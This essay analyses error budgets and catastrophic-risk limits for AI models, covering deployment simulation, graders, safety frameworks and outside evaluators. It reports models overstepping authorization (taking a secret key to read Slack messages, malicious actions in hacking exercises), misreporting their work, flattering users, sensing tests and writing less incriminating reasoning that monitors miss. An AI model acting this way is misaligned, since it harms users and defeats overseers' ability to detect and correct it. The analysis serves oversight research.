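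A company could adopt a narrower definition that graders can apply consistently. For example, it could count a failure whenever the model gives a correct answer, the user objects without offering a reason, and the model changes its answer. That would produce a usable number, but it would miss much of what went wrong in April 2025, when the model cheered people on in situations that had no correct answer.

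### How often OpenAI's models misbehave

OpenAI has since developed *deployment simulation*, a way to estimate a model's misbehavior before launch. It takes a real past conversation, removes the final reply, and has the new model write another. A grader then checks the new replies for bad behavior. Because the conversations are real, the results should reflect everyday use better than tests that researchers designed to be difficult.

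For Astra, OpenAI used 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. Another model imitated the agent's usual tools. A monitor read Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and rated any misbehavior from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as turning off a monitoring system. In one case, an employee asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without clear authorization.

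OpenAI ran the same tasks with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The last row of this table applies a 0.1% limit on serious misbehavior, which is hypothetical:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks flagged at level 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Tasks flagged at level 3 or above | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| Share of a 0.1% budget used | 135% | 63% |

Under that limit, Astra would have passed and Sol would have failed. With only 34 flags, chance affects the measured rate, but Astra's underlying rate is probably between 0.04% and 0.09%, still below the limit. The definition of a failure matters far more than chance. If OpenAI counted every flag from level 1 up, many of them for minor things such as overstating confidence, Astra's rate would be about 137 times the limit.

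Level 4 is for misbehavior that is part of a broader plan. OpenAI says the monitor has given that rating only by mistake or in artificial tests of the monitor.

### Why harder tests give higher rates

Other results for the same model are much worse because the testers were looking for problems. In simulated office work full of ambiguous instructions, 3.0% of Astra's attempts had a harmful outcome such as an unauthorized purchase, compared with 8.0% for Sol. Both models had OpenAI's usual rules about when to ask the user first.

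The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra went beyond the exercise and took malicious actions on the simulated internet, such as trying to get harmful code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did this in two of 500 runs.

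These tests are useful for finding faults and comparing models. But an error budget needs the rate in ordinary use, which a test made of hard cases can't provide. OpenAI's deception results have the same limitation. In coding tasks that OpenAI chose because they tempt models to report work they haven't done, Sol misrepresented its work about four times as often as Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) also includes a deception test.

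This limitation matters most for people in crisis. OpenAI simulates long conversations with users who raise self-harm, mental health problems or emotional dependence on the chatbot, and measures the share of the model's messages that follow its safety policies. Astra did better than Sol on all three topics. But OpenAI built these tests around cases its models had handled badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. The improvement in test results therefore doesn't tell us how many people in crisis get a bad reply.

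OpenAI could estimate that with deployment simulation, which it has already used on ChatGPT. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card has one forecast for ChatGPT conversations and another for internal work. The forecast in Astra's alignment results covers only employees' coding tasks, so it leaves out users like those who received the flattery in 2025.

### How accurate the forecasts are

Before launching GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI predicted how often the model would show 20 kinds of bad behavior in live use, then checked those predictions after the launch. The Daily Pac's *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) reports that the wider study drew on about 1.3 million conversations and that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7. The worst forecasts were off by a factor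 of about ten.

That is good enough to tell a common problem from a rare one, but a launch limit needs more precision. If a company with a 0.1% limit gets a forecast of 0.08%, a typical error could mean that the true rate is 0.12%. To allow for that error, it would need a forecast below 0.067%, or below 0.01% to allow for the worst errors. It could also launch to a small share of users first and measure the actual rate, as Google does with new software.

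A fixed list of behaviors can also miss new ones, as OpenAI's tests did with GPT-4o. During the study period, GPT-5.1 began using its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The Daily Pac reports that an automated audit would have caught this behavior before release.

For now, OpenAI simulates the traffic, grades the replies and publishes the results for its own models. It also repeated the exercise with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and compared the results with its estimates for live traffic. In a sample of that size, a behavior that occurs in three out of 100,000 replies has a 95% chance of appearing at least once. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* concludes that public conversations are informative enough for outside researchers to run such tests without private logs. They would still need access to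 the model before its release to influence the launch.

### Models that suspect a test

Forecasts also assume that a model behaves the same way in simulations as with real users. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this awareness may explain some of Astra's good results.

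OpenAI checked this by excluding every task in which either model showed such awareness, and Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags than Sol. That is fairly reassuring, but it excludes only the suspicions that a model wrote down. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs of one task. But Astra also showed awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned, and Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior in its tests were not substantial evidence either way.

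The monitor may also be worse at catching Astra's misbehavior. It judged misbehavior from the chain of thought, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to write anything incriminating there. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious misbehavior but only 42% of Astra's, the two models would have misbehaved equally often. Nothing suggests that the difference is that large, but we can't rule it out from the flag counts alone.

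### When the grader makes mistakes

A web server's error code is a fairly reliable sign that a request failed, but a grader's label is less reliable. When failures are rare, even a good grader can produce a very misleading failure count.

Suppose an AI company will stop a launch if more than 0.1% of a model's replies are bad. The true rate is 0.05%, so the model should pass. The company's grader catches 90% of bad replies and wrongly flags 0.5% of good ones. In a test of a million replies, it would produce these results:

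| | Replies | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 500 | 450 |
| Good | 999,500 | 4,998 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 5,448 |

The grader flags 0.54% of the replies, more than five times the limit, and about 92% of its flags are wrong. If the company knows the grader's error rates, it can correct for them:

true rate = (share flagged − false-flag rate) ÷ (share of bad replies caught − false-flag rate)

Here that is (0.5448% − 0.5%) ÷ (90% − 0.5%), which gives the right answer of 0.05%. But suppose the company believes that the false-flag rate is 0.45%. The formula then gives (0.5448% − 0.45%) ÷ (90% − 0.45%), or 0.106%, and the launch stops. An error of 0.05 percentage points has doubled the estimate. If the company used 0.55% instead, the formula would give a negative rate.

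Staff would have to check about 76,000 good replies by hand to measure the false-flag rate to within 0.05 percentage points. At a minute each, this would take roughly 1,270 hours.

Checking the flags would take much less work, about 33 hours for a random 2,000 of the 5,448 flagged replies. Staff would find that about 8% of the sample were really bad. That implies about 450 bad replies among all the flags and, if the grader catches 90% of bad replies, about 500 in total. Allowing for the margin of error, the rate would be between roughly 0.04% and 0.06%, safely under the limit. Barnes similarly advises companies that filter a model's replies to check a sample of the filter's decisions and work out how often it is wrong.

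But checking the flags doesn't show how many bad replies the grader missed. If it caught only 45% of them, the same 450 would imply a true rate of 0.1%, right at the limit. The company could mix in replies it knows are bad and count how many the grader finds, but those may be easier to spot than real ones. This also assumes that the staff agree on what a bad reply is, and they may not agree about flattery.

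### How long a repair takes

On the Google podcast, Ferreira described several ways to fix a model that is already in use:

| Repair | Rough time |
|---|---|
| Block the exact wording of a harmful request | Minutes |
| Train the model on one narrow problem | A few hours, plus a few more to release it |
| Do a further round of general training | Weeks |

The quickest repair is also the weakest, because a user can get around it by changing a few words. Barnes says companies can also change a model's standing instructions and filters almost immediately, although models don't always follow instructions. OpenAI did this on the Sunday night, then took about a day to return fully to the old model.

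These times matter because a popular chatbot can use up a budget quickly. Suppose a new model gives bad replies 2% of the time, and the limit is 0.1% over 28 days. The burn rate is 20 times the allowed rate, so the budget lasts about 34 hours. If the company took 24 hours to go back to the old version, it would use 71% of the budget. If it had no suitable old version and needed three weeks of training, it would use the budget 15 times over.

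A launch freeze wouldn't protect users in the meantime, because the faulty model is already running and the repair is a new release. The repair may also cause a different problem. Ferreira describes a loop in which his team fixes a new fault and the fix then causes something else.

### Cutting an agent's autonomy

One proposal from August 2026 would restrict what a model may do while it is running. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, apply error budgets to AI agents that make decisions for a company. The budget is the number of bad decisions the agents may make:

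budget = (1 − SLO) × number of decisions

With a 99.9% target and 200,000 decisions a month, the agents have a monthly error budget of 200 bad decisions. These include invented actions, breaches of policy, actions outside the agents' assigned scope and overspending. The company gives the agents more freedom while plenty of the error budget remains, and moves decisions back to people as the budget runs down. For example, an agent that handles refunds might approve refunds of up to $500 by itself while more than half the error budget is left, and up to $50 after that. Once the error budget is gone, a person would have to approve every refund.

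This would protect customers sooner than a launch freeze, without waiting for a repair. But the company would need people to take over the decisions. At a minute each, 200,000 decisions would take about 3,300 hours a month, the full-time work of around 21 people. A company that had adopted agents to save on staff probably wouldn't have them. Telukunta and colleagues argue elsewhere in the paper that people can't oversee large numbers of agents without a lot of automated help, so the company may be least able to use their fallback when it most needs it.

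Under the formula, the budget also grows with the number of decisions. If engineers changed an agent to record each refund as ten decisions instead of one, they would get ten times the budget for the same work.

Telukunta and two colleagues used public information to study 62 failures of AI agents, 22 software tools and 35 companies' use of agents. They didn't measure what happens when a company ties autonomy to a budget, including whether it reduces failures. All 35 companies scored in the lowest of the framework's five levels, while budget-controlled autonomy belongs to the highest. However, the scoring treated anything a company hadn't disclosed as absent. Telukunta and colleagues say they have run mechanisms like these at very large companies, but they give no results for the budget.

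### Different limits for different uses

A lawyer's research assistant and an experimental chatbot might run on the same model, and a mistake by the first could do far more harm. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, therefore sets a limit for each use of a model:

| Type of use | Failures allowed per 1,000 requests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-critical | 1 | Deciding who gets credit |
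| Customer-facing | 5 | Answering customers' questions |
| Internal | 20 | Searching company documents |
| Experimental | 100 | Trying out a prototype |

More serious failures count for more, with weights of 3 for critical, 2 for high, 1 for medium and 0.5 for low. Legal, compliance, product and engineering staff would agree on the category before anyone chose a model. That seems sensible, since engineers alone shouldn't decide how many people may wrongly lose access to credit.

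Bajaj illustrates the method with an invented lender whose credit assistant handles 100,000 requests in a month and has one critical failure and one high-severity failure. The two failures have a combined weight of 5, or 0.05 per 1,000 requests, which is 5% of the budget. The paper's table instead lists 50% and a warning status, although its formula and thresholds put the assistant well within the healthy range.

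The mistake matters because Bajaj uses the example to show that the weights draw attention to a few serious failures. Under the correct calculation, the lender could have 33 critical failures a month and still be within its strictest budget. The lender might consider that acceptable for credit decisions, but the same number would be alarming for medical triage, which is in the same category. Bajaj has published software that does the calculation, but doesn't report any company using the budgets.

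The paper's evidence about how failures are discovered is more useful. Bajaj classified 36 publicly documented failures, mostly of AI systems, and found that 19 (53%) had set off no alarm. People discovered them through audits or complaints, or by checking the output themselves. Dramatic cases are more likely to be publicly documented, so the share may be different for everyday faults. A failure that nobody detects uses none of the error budget. In the trial of the GPT-4o update, users gave good feedback and no test checked for flattery, so the update would probably have counted as healthy under Bajaj's formula too.

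## AI companies' safety frameworks and the risk of catastrophe

An AI company can measure how often its models flatter users, because flattery is common, but nobody can measure how often AI models help someone kill thousands of people, because no such case is known. For dangers like this, the largest AI companies have published *safety frameworks*, which are policies that specify what safeguards a model's abilities or risks require and when work must halt. Like an error budget policy, these frameworks can stop a launch, but most of their triggers are based on what a model can do rather than how likely it is to cause harm.

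### What triggers a halt

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to them: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds:

- A model is "High" if, for example, it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI must have strong safeguards in place before it releases such a model.
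- A model is "Critical" if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems without human help. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards that are good enough for this level.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for models with enough access and skill to sabotage the organizations that rely on them, and one for automated research. Anthropic would consider the last one crossed if its models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if automated research had plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. Doubling the pace would turn a ninefold yearly gain, for example, into an 81-fold one (9 × 9).

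Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) also uses capability thresholds, which it calls "critical capability levels". When a model reaches one, the company must make a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable before releasing the model widely. An internal governance body judges the argument.

OpenAI and Anthropic also make these decisions internally:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
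|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk | A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders | Staff experts, who draft a Risk Report |
| Who decides | Senior leadership, which can reject the group's advice | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who oversees them | The board's safety committee | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose the board |

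Anthropic's board and trust must approve a Risk Report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on Anthropic adding little to the risk that other companies' models already pose. None of the three frameworks gives anyone outside the company a veto.

A capability threshold is a bit like the seven-day limit for a standard repair at a US nuclear plant. Both are easy to apply, but they ignore whatever else is adding to the risk. If a company released five models that were each slightly below a threshold, none would trigger any action, but each would use up part of a risk budget. Anthropic partly deals with this by publishing a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses the overall risk from all its public models, but it hasn't set a numerical limit on that risk.

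### Anthropic's promise to pause

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026.

Anthropic's reason was that the danger to society depends on what every AI developer does. It argued that if it paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would determine how fast the industry moved, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen. It now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures on its own.

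Anthropic must still delay a highly capable model until its safeguards are good enough if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards. Neither condition covers the most likely case, a close race in which Anthropic isn't sure what its rivals are doing. The company says it would strongly consider pausing then, but it doesn't have to.

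OpenAI and Google DeepMind also allow themselves to take competitors' behavior into account. This is reasonable for any one company, but every company can do the same, and if each of five companies will pause only when the other four do, none will pause first.

Critics took the change as a broken promise. On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and its organizers gave the removal as one of their reasons.

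The timing of the policy change is also awkward. On February 10, Anthropic (2026) reported that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold for automated research, but that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the policy, and it revised the definition of that threshold in April and again in July.

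This partly resembles JPMorgan's switch to a new risk model in the middle of a breach. In both cases, people inside the company changed a rule that was about to restrict them, and nobody outside had to agree. Anthropic's change is easier to defend because, by its own assessment, it had not passed its limit, and it published both the change and its reasons.

### Safety goals with dates

Anthropic has replaced the old commitment with a published Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists safety goals with target dates, and it grades its own progress. It hopes the roadmap will help safety work compete with commercial priorities, much as SREs needed reliability work to compete with product launches.

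Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, for example, reports on a goal the company set in February 2026. By January 1, 2027, it wanted to be able to find ways around its own filters against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty program, which pays people for finding such weaknesses. Staff built an automated system, compared it with the bug bounties run between April and September, and met the goal on October 6.

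The engineers who built it can show a promotion committee a public goal, a comparison and a completion date nearly three months early. This evidence shows that they did something difficult that the company had said it needed, which is about as much as a developer can show for many features. It doesn't prove that they prevented an attack.

The frameworks help safety staff in another way. If a model needs certain safeguards before release, the people who build them make the launch possible. They may get more credit for that than for preventing harm, just as the nuclear analyst may get more credit for adding three days of electricity sales. The drawback is that someone who finds the safeguards inadequate has only delayed a launch.

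Outsiders can't easily tell how a company treats the people who assess catastrophic risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that does this work. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

### Two slowdowns in 2026

OpenAI's rule about Critical models got its first real test on August 7, 2026, when the company announced that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards. Acting on a suspicion is sensible when the alternative is to wait for an attack to confirm it.

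OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, partly because of the Hugging Face break-in. This stage of training rewards a model for good results. The company also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Many other jobs involving Astra stayed paused until engineers moved them to more secure systems, but some training continued because it already met the new requirements.

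The new monitoring resembles the paging systems that SREs use. Software checks a model's activity and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A model could therefore have about an hour before anyone stops it, which might be too long if the model is good at hacking. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of whatever it monitors.

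OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, confirmed that Astra was Critical, the first of the company's models to reach that level. OpenAI released Astra the same month with stronger safeguards. The framework allowed this because the halt it requires lasts only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI could therefore end the halt by writing a standard and deciding that it had met that standard. Its work may well have been excellent, but the framework doesn't require anyone else to check it.

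Anthropic's slowdown in November had no such trigger. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company delayed a model's release, limited employees' use of it, and might extend the delay in January. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) instead describes a delay of at least six weeks in training its next generation of models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision.

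Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from model development to safety and security, in addition to dozens it had already moved. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened. One morning's price can have many causes, but the rise suggests that a short delay need not frighten investors.

Both slowdowns were real and expensive. OpenAI's framework probably helped cause the first, because it had listed the danger in advance. The second depended on the judgment of Amodei and his colleagues, and a different chief executive could have decided otherwise without breaking the policy.

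### Employees who think the models are too dangerous

Many of the people who work most closely with the models are less confident in their safety than the official assessments would suggest. Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) reports that many employees at both companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. Employees are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. The Hugging Face break-in supports this, because it happened during a test.

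Anthropic lets employees report possible violations of its policy anonymously and protects them from retaliation. It also shares complete Risk Reports with at least 200 employees. But if one of them reads a report and thinks the risk of catastrophe is ten times too high, she has no violation to report as long as her colleagues followed the procedures. Her position is much like that of the testers who had doubts about OpenAI's GPT-4o update. A numerical limit would at least give her something to compare her estimate with.

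### Proposals for a numerical limit

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give the general form of such a limit. A company might promise that its model won't raise the probability of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. They consider this more principled than a capability threshold, because it limits what people actually worry about, but harder to evaluate reliably. So they recommend that companies choose a tolerable level of risk, use it to set their capability thresholds, and then rely mostly on those thresholds for decisions.

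This seems a good compromise because it would force a company to explain its choice of threshold without making a release depend on an estimate nobody trusts.

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, describe how to produce the estimates. They object that companies mostly measure capabilities, a source of risk but only one input to a risk model. The probability of harm also depends on who would misuse the AI model, what they would attack and what defenses they would face. An analyst should therefore write out each route from the AI model to the harm and estimate how likely each step is.

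Suppose analysts do this for criminals who use a model to attack a country's power grid. These figures are invented:

| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Groups that try in a year | 5 |
| Chance that a group gets past the model's safeguards | 2% |
| Chance that it then breaks into the grid's controls | 5% |
| Chance that it then causes a long blackout | 20% |

Multiplying these gives 0.001 long blackouts per year, or one every 1,000 years. A safety engineer who halved the second figure would halve the result, and could cite that reduction in her case for promotion.

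Companies can measure some of these steps, for example by testing how often expert attackers get past the safeguards. Most of the other estimates would have to come from experts' judgment. Touzet and colleagues want analysts to question experts in a structured way and check how accurate those experts are. Analysts can then run thousands of simulations with different values for each step to see how uncertain the total is. They also have to allow for links between the steps, since a group skilled enough to get past the safeguards is probably also better than average at breaking into a grid.

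The uncertainty can be huge. If all four estimates in the table are three times too low, the true rate is 81 times higher, or about one blackout every 12 years. If they are all three times too high, it is one every 81,000 years. Errors often partly cancel out, but not if the experts share a mistaken view of how capable criminals are.

Nuclear engineers use the same kind of multiplication, but with much better data. An AI company could argue about whether the second figure is 2% or 1% even though the third is mostly a guess. The company engineer's promotion case would also depend on colleagues accepting the other three numbers.

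Touzet and colleagues propose that developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. They also found that industries such as nuclear power and aviation combine risk estimates with strict guarantees against the worst events, much as Google uses error budgets but refuses to set one for certain losses. AI companies can't yet offer such guarantees, because they train their models rather than designing each part and don't fully understand how the trained models work.

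*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) surveys unsolved problems, including how to estimate the likelihood of harm and how to decide which risks are acceptable. These problems suggest that a numerical limit on catastrophic risk is not close to ready. The researchers attribute some of the problems to a lack of scientific agreement. Others arise because AI companies' practices conflict with established risk management, or because companies don't carry out agreed methods. The researchers deliberately propose no solutions.

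### CENTRY's budget

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, go furthest towards a literal risk budget. They define the risk R from an AI system as the expected amount of harm, which means multiplying the harm from each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results:

R = Σ (harm from an outcome × probability of that outcome)

The system is acceptable if its total risk, R, is no larger than a budget, B. Both are divided roughly among the system's data, hardware and models. CENTRY is meant to monitor how a system behaves, work out which of the three is probably making it riskier, and adjust how the system uses them before R exceeds B.

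The rule applies to the total risk, so one part of the system can exceed its budget. Suppose the budgets for data, hardware and models are 2, 1 and 3 units, and the estimated risks are 1, 1 and 4. Both total 6, so the system passes even though the risk from its models is a third over budget.

Expected harm is also a questionable measure for catastrophes. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people has an expected toll of 8,000 deaths. If CENTRY's formula measured harm in deaths, it would treat that chance the same as an accident certain to kill 8,000 people. Many people would consider the chance of extinction much worse, because nobody would be left to recover. A separate limit on the probability of the worst outcomes would help, like the NRC's second limit for large releases of radiation.

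Banerjee and Raju prove several guarantees about staying within the budget, under stated assumptions. But CENTRY can't directly observe R, the harms or their probabilities, so it infers levels of risk from the system's behavior. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that someone has to specify separately how to measure harm and how much is acceptable. A company could check CENTRY's estimates against what happened if a system makes thousands of small mistakes, but it couldn't do this for a catastrophe, so the two most important numbers would still be judgments.

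### What a clean record can prove

A short record without catastrophes puts only a loose upper limit on the risk per release. Suppose an AI company has released 20 models and none has caused a catastrophe. If each release had the same probability *p* of causing one, and the releases were independent, the chance of a clean record would be (1 − *p*)²⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 14%. So the company can say with 95% confidence only that the risk per release is below about 14%.

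Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which says that after *n* trials without an event, the upper limit is about 3/*n*. It gives 15% for 20 releases and gets more accurate as *n* grows. This table shows how many clean releases a company would need to support lower limits:

| Risk per release to rule out | Clean releases needed | Time at 20 releases a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 1.5 years |
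| 1% | About 300 | 15 years |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 | 150 years |
| 0.01% | About 30,000 | 1,500 years |

The true risk could be far below 14%, or even zero. The clean record just can't show it.

Software engineers had this argument about aircraft in the early 1990s. Regulators wanted the most critical systems to have less than about one catastrophic failure per billion hours. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) showed that no realistic amount of testing could establish this. By the rule of three, it would take three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one machine or 340 years on 1,000 machines running at once.

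Butler and Finelli also considered building several versions of a program and assuming they won't all fail together. They objected that establishing independence at very low failure rates takes as much testing as establishing the reliability of the whole system. Combining AI monitors raises the same problem, because monitors built from similar models could easily share blind spots. If two monitors each miss 1% of dangerous actions, and they miss them independently, both will miss only one in 10,000. But if the other also misses half of what one misses, both will miss one in 200.

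Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. If engineers begin with no strong opinion about a program's failure rate and it then runs for 1,000 hours without failing, they should give it roughly even odds of surviving another 1,000. By the same reasoning, the AI company has about even odds of getting through its next 20 releases without a catastrophe. Most people would start with a more optimistic view, and they may be right, but their confidence would come mainly from that starting view rather than from the company's record.

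Even these calculations are too optimistic for AI models, because successive models aren't repeated trials of one system. An aircraft's software stays the same during a test, whereas a new AI model usually has more abilities than the last one, different training and safeguards, and more access to other people's computers. If 19 of the 20 models were too weak to cause a catastrophe, their clean record is almost no evidence about the one that could. That leaves a single relevant trial, which puts the 95% upper limit on the chance of a catastrophe at 95%.

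Counting conversations instead of releases gives a much larger sample, but it doesn't solve the problem. After a billion conversations without a catastrophe, the rule of three gives an upper limit of three per billion. If the model has a billion conversations a day, that still allows three catastrophes a day. The conversations also aren't independent, since a single newly discovered trick could get past the safeguards in millions of them at once. And nearly all of them are with people who want help with their homework or code, so they are a poor guide to what the model would do for a determined attacker.

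Littlewood and Strigini also argue that a good record with earlier products justifies some confidence in a new one, but not nearly enough for targets this strict. A company that claims a risk of one in 10,000 per release must therefore rely mostly on arguments about how its model and safeguards work, and someone has to judge them.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Google calls its monitoring system a neutral third party. AI companies have recently begun to give access to outsiders who might fill that role for catastrophic risks. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. According to Johnson, Anthropic has also brought in SecureBio and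 the consulting firm Accenture.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November, with four organizations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI agrees on a scope with each of them. The organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The arrangement also has procedures for settling disputes and disclosing conflicts of interest.

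This is much better than reading only what a company chooses to publish, as METR's work on the Hugging Face break-in showed. An evaluator who works at both companies can also notice if one is unusually careless.

The comparison with bank examiners makes the companies' oversight look stronger than it is, though. An examiner works for a regulator that can order a bank to change. Anthropic and OpenAI invited METR's staff, who can report a problem but can't stop a release. Even a regulator's authority only helps if the regulator uses it, which JPMorgan's failed to do in 2012.

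Anthropic has separate rules for outside reviews of its Risk Reports. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust has to approve them. They get the report with almost nothing removed and have 30 days to comment publicly. But Anthropic has to arrange a review only if the trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The company can also go ahead before the review is finished.

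It would be more useful if evaluators had to approve in advance any change to a threshold or to the method for testing it, as the NRC does at nuclear plants. They would only need to prevent a company from loosening its limit without a good reason, not to prove that a model was safe.

Access may not be enough, since the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that the most advanced models are becoming harder to monitor.

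### Who should set the limit

Treynor Sloss thought the business should decide how reliable a service needs to be. This works for a photo site because its users bear most of the harm, can complain and can leave. But someone whose power goes out in an AI-assisted attack may never have used the model. Hugging Face's customers had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests.

A company that weighs only its own losses will take too much risk. Suppose releasing a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $2 trillion of damage, and a six-week delay would halve that chance but cost the company $600 million. The delay reduces expected damage by $1 billion, so it is worthwhile for society. But if the company is worth $500 billion, it can't lose more than that even if courts make it pay for everything. Its expected saving from the delay is at most $250 million, so it does better financially by releasing the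 model at once.

Companies still have some good arguments for setting the limits themselves. They know the most about their models and can react quickly, as OpenAI did when it tightened its controls on Astra within days. Anthropic changed its policy five times between February and July 2026. If a regulator had written the same details into law, the thresholds would probably have stayed outdated for years. A public body might also be too cautious, because people blame regulators more readily for disasters than for delays to medical advances.

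When the possible harm is large and falls on strangers, the arguments for having outsiders set the limits are better than those for leaving it to the company. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set risk thresholds. A limit set by regulators would also bind competitors, which would address the problem that led Anthropic to drop its promise. Anthropic thinks its recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which arguments are good enough.

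*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes American legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and limit how fast companies can use AI to build better AI. According to Johnson, Amodei suggests that a federal center could decide when a pause is warranted. Nolan reports that he also wants companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. A waiting period is easier to verify than a risk budget because anyone with access to the records can check whether the company waited, but it doesn't ensure that staff find the model's problems in that time.

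Lifland argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that this falls well short. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants American companies to pause AI research soon while the government tries to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. They disagree mainly about how long it would take to make very powerful models safe, and a national limit looks much less useful if Lifland is right.

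The European Union has gone part of the way towards public limits. Companies can use its code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all signed it. For each serious risk, such as cyberattacks or loss of control over a model, a company that signs has to:

- estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, in numbers or in words
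- define measurable levels of risk, based on capabilities and optionally on estimates of risk as well
- explain which levels it considers acceptable, and leave a safety margin
- go ahead with developing or releasing a model only if it judges the risks acceptable

The company also has to give its framework and a report on each model to the EU's AI Office, and usually has to bring in independent evaluators. So a public body requires a limit and can question it, but the company still proposes the limit. This is stricter than a purely voluntary framework, since breaches of the AI Act can lead to fines. But the code doesn't specify how large a chance of catastrophe is tolerable, so two companies could set very different limits while both following it.
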